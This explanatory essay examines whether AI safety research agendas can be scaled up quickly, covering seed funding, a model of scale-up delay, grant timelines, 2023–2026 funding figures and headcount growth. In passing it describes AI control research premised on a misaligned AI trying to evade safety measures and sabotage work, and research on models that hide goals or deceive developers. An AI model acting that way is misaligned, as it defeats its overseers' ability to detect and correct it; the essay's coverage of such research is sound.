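# Whether AI safety research agendas can be scaled up quickly once they show promise

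## The strategy of starting small and expanding later

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing large, unintended harm. Much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, so researchers disagree about which problems will matter and which methods will still work when those systems arrive. They pursue many research agendas at once, each a line of work whose contributors share a problem, a set of methods and a standard of success. Some funders and strategists propose funding a small amount of early work on many agendas, then expanding the few that do well. This plan works only if expansion is quick compared with the time left before dangerous AI systems arrive. For example, a method that needs six years to grow from a first good result into something AI companies use won't help if dangerous systems arrive in three years.

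Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. In one of these, AI control, researchers assume that an AI system is misaligned and actively trying to get round its safety measures, and they look for protocols that would let people get useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Another agenda, pragmatic interpretability, belongs to the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers use light tools, such as probes that read a model's internal activity, on specific safety problems, and have given up on reverse-engineering the whole model. The review's online edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, defines success for this agenda as a monitoring or control tool with a measurable effect on something like the detection of hidden goals.

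### Why fund many agendas at once

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) found that the case for running competing projects in parallel is clearest when the technical advances sought are large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. AI safety meets the first two conditions. Agendas can also appear with little notice. One example is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly. Arb Research lists it as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work.

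Early work is fairly cheap too, to judge by the largest recent example. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes a first round that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute funded 60 projects, in fields from learning theory to economics, from a £27m pot, an average of about £450,000 each. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, argues that small donors should seed a range of approaches because they are uncertain which will succeed, and that very large funders will later scale up the organisations that exist by then.

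A seed grant works like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a known price. The funder pays a little now to learn about an agenda, and pays the large sum only if the results are promising. In an invented example, 20 agendas look equally plausible, and two of them would work at scale. A seed grant costs $1m and an expansion costs $40m. Expanding all 20 would cost $800m, while seeding all 20 and expanding the two good ones would cost $100m.

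The comparison with finance is imperfect because the holder of a share option can exercise it, whereas a small donor who seeds an agenda has no claim on the money that would expand it. That money belongs to somebody else, who may have changed plans. When the UK institute announced its 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later said in its notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that large funders pay rebates to the earlier backers of projects they take over. This would reward good seeding but would still not guarantee the follow-on money.

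The option also has an expiry date that nobody knows. It lapses when dangerous AI arrives, and exercising it takes time.

### The scale-up delay and its four stages

The scale-up delay is the time from the result that shows an agenda is promising until its methods are in use on frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Its four stages are funding, staffing, research and adoption. The funding stage lasts until the larger budget is available to spend. The staffing stage lasts until the new people can do useful work, and its length depends heavily on how many experienced researchers have time to supervise them. In the research stage, the enlarged team turns the promising result into a method that works reliably on large models. The adoption stage consists of building that method into the training, testing or guarding of a deployed model.

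As an illustration, let funding take 6 months, staffing 8, research 6 and adoption 4. The sum is 24 months.

Six months is a reasonable estimate of the wait for funding. *We need unhobbled donors* puts the usual wait for a decision at three to six months. The UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, and the first awards came nearly seven months later, on 20 February 2026, the date of the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some procedures are faster. The UK AI Security Institute's timetable for grant applicants allows two to four weeks for shortlisting, typically two for the full application and up to four for the decision, so about ten weeks at most before anyone signs an agreement. But the timetable starts only when someone opens the application. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026),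 a hiring appeal from the funder Coefficient Giving, says that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

The stages can overlap. If an organisation starts recruiting three months before its grant is final, and engineers at an AI company begin adapting the method two months before the research is finished, the total falls from 24 months to 19. The organisation then bears the risk that the grant will fall through, and the company bears the risk that the method will fail. More overlap is possible if they have the money and are willing to take the risk, but adoption cannot begin until there is a method to adopt.

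### What a shorter delay is worth

Say that the signal, the result that separates the promising agendas from the rest, comes in year 2, and write L for the scale-up delay in years. The methods are then ready at year 2 + L. Let the arrival date of dangerous AI follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 years, which amounts to a constant risk of about 18% a year. The chance that the methods are ready in time is

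exp(−(2 + L)/5).

For a delay of one year this comes to 0.55, for two years 0.45, and for four years 0.30.

Each year taken off the delay multiplies the chance by 1.22, whatever the starting delay. Cutting the delay from four years to two therefore raises the chance by about half. For a funder with many seed grants, this would help as much as finding 50% more agendas that work. Few funders could find that many by making more seed grants, because they presumably fund the most plausible candidates first.

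The same arithmetic can be used to test whether waiting for the signal is worthwhile at all. In the invented example above, with a two-year delay, $100m spent on seeding and then expanding yields two working agendas, each with a 0.45 chance of being in time, or 0.90 timely agendas on average. A funder who skips the seeds and spends the $100m at once can expand two and a half agendas chosen blindly, of which an average of 0.25 will work. Without the two-year wait, the chance of being in time rises to 0.67, but the expected yield is only 0.17 timely agendas. Seeding therefore yields about five times as much, and it would remain the better strategy until the mean arrival time fell to about one year, provided that the seeds do reveal which agendas work.

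Expanding all 20 agendas at once costs eight times as much as the seeding plan and yields 1.34 timely agendas instead of 0.90. A funder with billions and a short horizon might accept the higher cost. The main practical obstacle is that no field could staff 20 expansions at once.

How much a shorter delay is worth depends on the expected date, and not in the obvious direction.

| Mean time until dangerous AI | Chance in time, L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | Gain from cutting L from 4 to 2 |
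|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 years | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 20 years | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Faster expansion raises the chance of delivering in time by the largest proportion when dangerous AI is expected soonest. With a mean arrival time of two years, cutting the delay from four years to two nearly triples that chance. The absolute gain is largest at intermediate arrival times, because even a fast expansion usually comes too late if dangerous AI is very near, and a slow one usually comes in time if it is far off. For a small cut in the delay L, the absolute gain peaks when the mean arrival time equals 2 + L, the whole time to delivery. For the cut from four years to two, it peaks at a mean close to five years.

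Nobody knows which row of the table applies. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down the date and that people should plan their portfolio of work around that uncertainty. The exponential distribution is a strong assumption, because it makes the danger equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. By contrast, if everyone knew that dangerous AI would arrive at the end of year 5, a delay of under three years would do no harm, but a longer one would make the work too late. The formula also treats late or unfinished work as worthless, which is not quite true. Correcting for these simplifications would not change the direction of the result, but the figures are not accurate to two decimal places.

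### Capacity to build before the winner is known

A funder who wants to shorten the delay can start some of the work before an agenda shows promise, but nobody yet knows which agenda the work should support.

Mentors, managers, computing power and general research tools avoid the difficulty because they can serve whichever agenda succeeds. Together they make up transferable capacity. Other resources serve only one agenda, such as a team trained in one method or a dataset built for one kind of experiment. In the invented example, a funder who wanted a dedicated team ready for each possible winner would have to build 20 teams, and 18 would go unused. A shared pool large enough for two expansions costs a tenth as much.

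Suppose such a pool cuts the staffing stage from eight months to two. The total delay then falls from 24 months to 18, and the chance of delivering in time rises from 0.45 to 0.50. At the $100m plan's implied price per timely agenda, this improvement is worth about $10m, so the pool pays for itself if holding staff and equipment ready costs less than $5m per expected winner. Saving the same six months with twenty dedicated teams, at $5m each, would cost $100m.

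The two kinds of capacity differ by degree. An engineer who has trained large models can move between most agendas, while a researcher with three years of practice in one kind of interpretability can apply only some of that experience elsewhere. The more an agenda depends on such specialists, the less a funder can do in advance to shorten the delay in expanding it.

Economists have studied the related problem of when a firm should start building a plant that takes years to complete. The textbook advice under uncertainty is to wait. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that this holds when construction is quick. When construction takes long enough, investment rises with uncertainty at first, then falls once uncertainty is high. In the model of *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, firms facing a long lag invest slightly earlier and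 build a smaller plant. The intuition is that a firm that waits for good news misses good market conditions while it builds. These models concern profit and don't include a catastrophe at an unknown date, so they only loosely support the case for early capacity. Still, starting earlier and building smaller is close to the strategy supported by the argument about shared pools.

### Two meanings of absorptive capacity

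Writers on this subject often say that AI safety lacks absorptive capacity, and the phrase has two meanings.

The older use of the term "absorptive capacity" comes from the study of firms. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related matters. A firm cannot acquire it simply by hiring, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and needs, which newcomers learn only by working there. They cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate properly.

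Funders use "absorptive capacity" differently, to mean how much extra money, or how many extra people, a field can take in per year before the added work loses most of its value. *What's wrong with grantmaking* uses the term in this sense, and its author doubts that any philanthropic field so young, "with this little absorptive capacity", has ever taken in so much new funding. Grantmakers also speak of an organisation's "room for more funding". Even this simpler quantity is hard to observe. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one reader named five organisations that could each use another $10m, and asked why they were not fully funded if money was available. The grantmaker answered that an organisation may want a wider mix of donors, may have good uses for money that still fall below the funder's bar, or may be in a queue that nobody has had time to get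 to. An unfilled funding gap can therefore reflect the funder's limits as easily as the field's.

Unless a source says otherwise, the funders' meaning of absorptive capacity is the one that matters for the speed of expansion. But Cohen and Levinthal's older meaning explains a good deal about why that speed is limited, and it strengthens the case for seeding in two ways. First, they observed that research produces both findings and people who can understand later findings. A small team that has worked on an agenda for two years therefore shortens the later expansion, even if its own results were modest. Second, the team is better able to judge whether the agenda is promising. Expertise in a field lets a firm judge what an intermediate advance implies for the eventual worth of a technology, whereas a firm that never invested may not notice the advance at all. That firm then has no reason to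 start investing, and catching up becomes more expensive every year, a condition Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout". For AI safety, this implies that an agenda with no seed funding may be impossible to expand quickly later, however strong the case for it has become. Adoption can also be delayed, because an AI company without staff who know an agenda will be slow to see why its results matter.

### Earlier arguments about when to spend

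The question of whether to work on AI risk now or save resources for later is more than a decade old. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) began with what he described as nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the approach was wrong, that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, this makes an hour of labour worth more the later it comes.

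But Ord also gave several reasons to act early. A change of course does more good the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Some labour produces more labour, and Ord thought that one early hour spent on building a movement could well yield a hundred hours later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each step must wait for the one before. He concluded that general-purpose resources such as money, influence and committed people should come first, and direct research on particular risks mostly later. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour that produced growth or a better direction might have ten times as much.

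The argument for transferable capacity developed from this one, which relies on two assumptions about speed. Ord expected movement-building to grow by double-digit percentages each year until it reached a plateau, and he assumed that people could turn general resources into direct work fairly quickly once the threat became clearer. He was least sure about serial depth, but the business examples he knew suggested lags of a couple of years at most. A two-year lag hardly mattered over the 25 to 35 years he took from surveys of AI experts, but it would use up 40% of a five-year horizon. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem on the shorter horizon, because the systems in question now have recognisable predecessors. Both halves of his argument have therefore shifted towards earlier direct work.

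Ord added a qualification, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If dangerous AI comes early, few people will have worked on the problem by then, and because extra labour has diminishing returns, each person's work will have made more difference. This is a reason to do some direct research now as a hedge, even for someone who expects dangerous AI to come late.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly a single funder should spend its capital on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Each year the funder divides its capital among research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn interest. Research and influence accumulate, and the chance of a good outcome rises with them along an S-shaped curve. The funder picks the spending schedule that maximises this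 chance, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI. The best schedules spent between 5% and 35% of capital a year in the decade to 2030, compared with an actual rate of at most about 3%. The 35% rate was for the case in which AGI comes soon and safety is hard, and the 5% rate was for hard safety with a median arrival date of 2050.

These percentages are sensitive to the inputs. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an earlier model, in which the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even when AGI was close. The best constant rate in Cook and Corlouer's model was 4% to 6% when nearly all its parameters were uncertain.

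In Cook and Corlouer's model, the research gained in a year grows with that year's spending raised to the power 0.3. Doubling the budget therefore yields 1.23 times as much research, and multiplying it by ten yields only twice as much. Nothing else limits the speed of expansion. Spending can jump from any level to any other overnight, and the yield does not depend on the previous year's spending. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this limitation, writing that grantmakers can seed projects and so build capacity, which would make later money go further. Because their model holds returns constant, it leaves out this benefit, which seeding is meant to provide.

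Even so, the rule implies that late surges of spending are inefficient. Ignoring interest, ten units of money spread over ten years buy five times as much research as ten units spent in one. Cook and Corlouer were even more pessimistic about the last months before AGI. They considered a "fire alarm", a period of about six months in which everyone knows that AGI is imminent. They guessed that a funder could spend only about a tenth of its capital in that time, because assets are hard to sell, transactions are slow and people doubt the alarm. They also assumed that doubling the money in this period would add about 3.5% to the research done, whereas doubling the stock of earlier research would add 23%. These are guesses, some of which Cook reports making after five minutes' thought, but they reflect a belief that research capacity has to exist before the emergency.

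Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, talent will be scarcer than money, and projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars will be hard to find, because there is too little time to start organisations and train researchers. Forethought therefore thinks experienced researchers who can begin at once should concentrate on short timelines, while funders have more leverage if automation comes nearer 2035, because they can then raise spending gradually. It allows for one large exception, that AI workers might do the research. As soon as one of them could do the job, a funder could hire as many equally skilled AI workers as it could pay for.

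## What the money that arrived after 2023 produced

The years since 2023 are a rough test of how far money alone can speed up AI safety research. Philanthropists have increased their grants to the field several-fold, while the number of researchers has grown much more slowly.

### Grants from 2023 to 2026

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did the charitable fund through which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed AI safety and other causes. People who had left their jobs to start safety projects found within months that the money was gone. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, estimated that it was short by about $450,000 a month. The AI safety teams at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder, had money but too few staff to give it out.

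Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so its figures make the best yearly series. The figures from 2024 onwards come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the field). The 2023 figure comes from McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, as quoted on Longterm Wiki.

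| Year | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $46m | |
| 2024 | $168m | different definitions |
| 2025 | $351m | 2.1 times |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected | at least 2.8 times |

The jump in funding between 2023 and 2024 is probably much smaller than it looks. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical research alone came to about $40m in 2024, so an outside tally of "AI safety" for 2023 may have left out much of what the later totals include. Funding did grow after that. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

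All these sums are commitments, money that a funder has approved for a named recipient, who may take years to spend it. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, the lab that pioneered AI control, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. As a rough correction, if grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, they would have spent about $260m in 2025 and $675m in 2026.

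Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving gave over $1bn in 2025 across all the causes it supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. About a third of that went to AI safety. The $1bn expected for 2026, by contrast, is for AI safety alone.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking or giving money, is the most useful source on the other funders. It lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, as going from $60m in 2025 to $350m in 2026, Macroscopic Ventures from $30m to $100m, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250m. The nine funders with figures for both years total about $540m in 2025 and nearly $1.8bn in 2026.

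That total is a rough estimate. The Longview forecast doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation forecast is a guess based on $130m of grants so far. The total also counts some money twice, because one funder gives through another. The bulletin includes the whole $35m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn, gave in 2025, although 86% of it went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Adding grantees' announcements would count more money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, describes commitments to one research organisation from several funders already in the bulletin.

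According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and investors have put about $268m into safety start-ups. The philanthropic sums planned for 2026 may have put philanthropy ahead again. All these totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which employ a large share of the researchers.

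### Anthropic's listing and the founders' pledges

Much larger sums have been pledged or planned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that pledge at $112bn at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75bn at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

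None of this money is available to AI safety researchers yet, and most of it may never be. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are statements of intention with no deadline. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The sums also rise and fall with the share price.

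The donors could also give to many other causes. The charities preparing for the windfall include some that send cash to poor households and others that study the welfare of wild animals, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will continue to do its AI safety and interpretability research inside the company. The Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving, and the one possible use Anthropic named was the effect of AI on jobs.

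Even if the founders gave away only 5% of their pledge each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $560m a year, well above what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American giving across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That is a projection, and nobody has promised the money.

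Stan concludes from this that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' share prices. That is worrying because if those prices fell, the budgets of the companies' critics would shrink too, and organisations that had expanded because of the boom would face what FTX's grantees faced in 2022. But holding AI shares also partly insures funders against short timelines, provided they can sell in time. The shares are likely to be worth most in the futures where AI advances fastest, which are also the futures where safety research is most urgent.

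Money from new donors will take time to reach researchers. A donor who sells shares in April 2027 and then spends six months finding advice and approving grants would start paying researchers in October. Many will take longer. Donors often use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and sets no deadline for granting the money. American accounts of this kind held over $326bn in the 2024 financial year, and in a typical year more than a third of them make no grants. Coefficient Giving is therefore spending before the new money arrives. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more than the same amount in two years.

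### How a grant gets made, and how long it takes

Before a funder pays for an outside proposal, someone there opens it, an investigator studies the plan and the people, a more senior colleague approves the grant, and the two sides sign an agreement. If nobody has proposed the project, the funder must first notice that it is missing and find someone to lead it.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched with just over £15m, shows how these steps work in an open competition. Staff assessed each of the 800-odd applications for relevance, feasibility, novelty and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with staff on their plans and budgets, then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty of the original applicants, about one in thirteen, won grants ranging from £50,000 to £1m.

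The fund grew to £27m during the review because OpenAI put in £5.6m and Microsoft and others joined. At the average grant size, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, so the extra money funded roughly 27 more, all from a shortlist the institute had already drawn up. In this competition, at least, money was scarcer than acceptable proposals. The promised second round is unlikely in 2026, and applicants who narrowly missed the first have had no other chance at this fund.

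Private funders can move much faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, for a new organisation that will combine mathematical theory with experiments on alignment. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. An initial $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days.

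| Grant or round | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman's institute, Coefficient Giving | first conversation | approval | 12 days |
| Resolution, Coefficient Giving | first conversation | confirmation | 6 weeks |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | application deadline | recommendations due | 2 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | deadlines from April to July | recommendations due September to November | about 4 to 5 months |
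| UK Alignment Project | launch | first awards | nearly 7 months |

Coefficient Giving got faster partly by removing approvals. For a typical grant, one person besides the investigator now has to actively agree, and the organisation has cut other steps for proposals that are clearly good enough. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, uses the same evaluation method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund but plans four rounds a year, with less work for applicants and evaluators.

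The two quickest cases are not typical, and a funder naturally publicises its fastest times. Both involved people the funder had little need to investigate. Tsimerman holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. An unknown team with an equally good idea would wait longer, if only because its proposal would join a queue.

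Still, six weeks is a fair estimate for an agenda that already has a respected leader and an interested funder. In the example where dangerous AI is five years away on average, cutting the funding stage from six months to six weeks raises the chance of delivering in time by about 8%. That gain is worth having, but the other three stages account for most of the delay.

### Whether grantmakers are the constraint

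Coefficient Giving has long maintained that it is short of grantmakers rather than money. In a spring 2026 hiring appeal, it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m. By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants as their main work. If together they direct $1bn a year, each is responsible for an average of $17m to $33m.

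The best evidence for the claim comes from Coefficient Giving's hiring. Its technical safety team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40m in 2024 to more than $140m in 2025. The team judged that the benefit per dollar had stayed about the same. If that is right, good projects had been going unfunded because there were too few people to evaluate them. But the team was judging its own grants, long before most of the research could have succeeded or failed.

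Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was the reader who objected that five known organisations could each absorb another $10m. His examples were the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the fellowship programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary evaluators for a month or two, who hand out millions of dollars using fairly ordinary judgement about which groups are good and short of money. Alexander argued to Coefficient Giving that if this works, it could use the same method and would hardly need more grantmakers. If it doesn't work, he said, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and ought to stop.

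Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who answered him, did not really accept either half. He wrote that Coefficient Giving already supported many of the fund's grantees and was happy to support them generously, and that private information made him doubtful about some of the others. His main point was that he expected new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks, designing an organisation to supply it and recruiting a founder. This work takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, which is nearly all that the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. Another commenter noted that almost all of Alexander's five had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year, although perhaps less than he had in mind.

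Muehlhauser's account of hiring makes the shortage seem harder to fix. He wrote that good candidates can come straight from university, as several of his colleagues did. But a team can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Coefficient Giving regularly hires fewer people in a round than it planned to.

Each man seems right about a different sort of grant. Enlarging an organisation with a good record needs little investigation, so a funder short of staff can give away more money by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving has since done this. Most of the grants above $20m that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and three of its recipients, Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, account for nearly $300m. Starting a new organisation takes longer, and the staff shortage persists there. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main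 thing that keeps it from doing more. It has also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives.

If funders seed agendas first and expand them later, each agenda will already have a team, a leader and two or three years of results when it is time to expand. Alexander thought that kind of expansion was easy. Funding an agenda that nobody has seeded takes a sort of grantmaking that is still scarce.

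Large grants, however, concentrate the field's money on groups that a few people already know and trust. Coefficient Giving provides most of the budget of many organisations. If its grantmakers misjudge an agenda, few other funders are big enough to correct the mistake.

### How many people the money has brought in

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers (FTEs) in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy and other work. For 2025, it estimates about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

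To reach the 2025 figure, the author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, then estimated the number of staff at each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The post calls this estimate an "intuitive guess". The count of technical staff at AI companies includes only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, so it leaves out people who do some safety research alongside other duties.

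Readers soon found mistakes. Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than the figure given, and another said that dozens of organisations were missing. A third noticed that the revisions always raised the estimates. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016, for example, had gone from fewer than 50 to more than 100. If the pattern continued, the commenter estimated, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200, which is 50% to 100% above the current count.

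The method distorts the growth rate more than the total. The author assumed that every organisation had had its present staff since the year it was founded, so the 30 or so people counted at Google DeepMind appear in the data from 2010. This overstates staff numbers in the early years and makes growth look too slow. Comparing the 2022 estimate with the 2025 one makes growth look too fast, because the newer list is longer partly as a result of better counting.

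The results are still close together. The fitted curve for technical staff rises by 21% a year, and a doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, gives 25% for what he calls deployed research talent. Kidd supplied some of the data for the headcount, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but growth of around a quarter each year is a reasonable working figure.

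The count stops at 2025, but at the same growth rates there would be between 730 and 760 technical FTEs in 2026 under the strict definition. AI companies have grown faster. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so safety researchers have probably become a smaller share of the people working on advanced AI.

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If technical staff grew by a quarter a year, their number rose by a factor of about 1.6 over the same period, and the money committed per researcher nearly quadrupled. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a sixfold budget would yield about 1.7 times as much research. The two figures agree partly by luck, since the number of researchers doesn't measure how much research they produce, but the model's low estimate of the return on sudden budget increases doesn't look unreasonable.

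There are innocent explanations for the gap. Much of the 2026 money arrived in the second half of the year, and the people it pays for will not show up in any count until 2027. Many safety researchers work for AI companies and never depended on philanthropy. Some of the money was also meant for things other than hiring. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for the best candidates. Higher salaries may keep good researchers from leaving, but they don't add new ones. Resolution plans to spend heavily on running AI systems that help with the reasoning, as well as on researchers. The figures show that the number of researchers has so far grown much more slowly than the funding, but they don't rule out faster growth later.

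Individual organisations can grow fast. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with a renewal worth more than twice its previous four years of support. This raises its support from less than $9m a year to nearly $23m. Redwood tried to grow quickly in its early years but then decided to shrink, before taking its present grant to expand again.

### Papers and organisations

The other available counts are harder to interpret. The number of papers in a list such as Arb Research's yearly review depends on how hard its editors looked and what they chose to include. The number of researchers who use the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but some of them were surely doing similar work before they adopted the label.

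Organisations are also hard to count. The list used for the headcount has 119, while Kidd puts the number that promote AI safety at about 150. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that a record 24 were founded in 2024, many of them specialist organisations of one to five people. If all 24 had been that small, they would have started with at most 120 staff in total.

Counts of papers and organisations don't measure progress. One surprising result can lead to dozens of follow-up papers that each add a little, as happened with emergent misalignment, while a careful demonstration that a popular method fails may save the field years but counts as one paper. A team that splits in two adds an organisation without adding a researcher. A funder deciding whether to expand an agenda wants to know whether its methods would work on a frontier model, and even a thousand papers might not answer that question.

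### The dispute over founding more organisations

New organizations could take on people and money that existing groups cannot absorb. Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued for starting more of them in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, soon after founding Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. He acknowledged that founding one could bias him. While hiring for Apollo, he had turned away many candidates he thought could do useful work, and he guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as jobs for them. The lower figure covers only people who could contribute within a month of being hired, while the higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent supervision.

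Hobbhahn's case also depended on his view that the field needed to grow tenfold every two years, because dangerous AI was possible by 2033 or sooner. He wrote that a handful of existing organisations might manage tenfold growth every four years. He thought little would be lost if attempts failed, because most of the people involved would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could join another group if theirs closed. He suggested a starter grant of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for teams of up to five.

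The field has fallen far short of his target. Tenfold growth every two years would have taken it from 400 FTEs in 2022 to more than 12,000 by 2025, but the actual count was 1,100. His starter grants now look tiny. At a maximum of $1.5m for a full team, $1bn would fund more than 600 teams in a year, and nobody thinks that many are waiting.

By late 2025 Kidd, who helps to run MATS, was making a similar case with newer numbers. Applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew by only a quarter. He blamed this partly on the field's culture, which gives more status to researchers than to people who build organisations, and partly on funders who had deliberately held back the growth of young groups. He also asked funders to invite applications specifically for new organisations, which Project Tailwind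 now does.

The sharpest complaint from Kidd's critics was about where the recruits end up. In a long reply, one critic argued that the field does not need new organisations merely to grow, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take in any number of recruits. But this critic said that growth meant "shoveling talent into" companies that are building the dangerous systems, where safety researchers come under pressure to play down the risks. Another commenter had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for AI safety. The clearest effect this person could trace to any single conversation was that a participant with no previous interest in the subject left another job to make OpenAI's models more capable.

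The figures from MATS do not support the strongest version of this complaint. About 80% of its alumni work on AI safety, and 22% of all alumni do so at for-profit companies. Kidd estimates that about 2% work on making models more capable at frontier companies. But MATS is reporting on its own graduates, and a job that looks harmless now may not look so later, as people who joined OpenAI in its early years discovered. Headcounts also don't measure the quality of the work. One commenter on Kidd's post claimed that most AI safety work, weighted by quality, already takes place inside the AI companies. If the best graduates go there, the 22% could still produce most of the value.

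A common defence of training programmes relies on ratios. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, a programme that trained 1,000 more safety researchers and lost half of them to capabilities work would still improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument holds only if the safety researchers' work makes AI safer. Sceptics think much of it makes today's models more obedient, and so more profitable, without solving the problem that more powerful systems would pose.

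The critics may be right that people who join AI companies lose some independence, but their move also shortens the scale-up delay, an advantage that neither side dwells on. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that a company will adopt an agenda's results sooner if it already employs people trained in that agenda.

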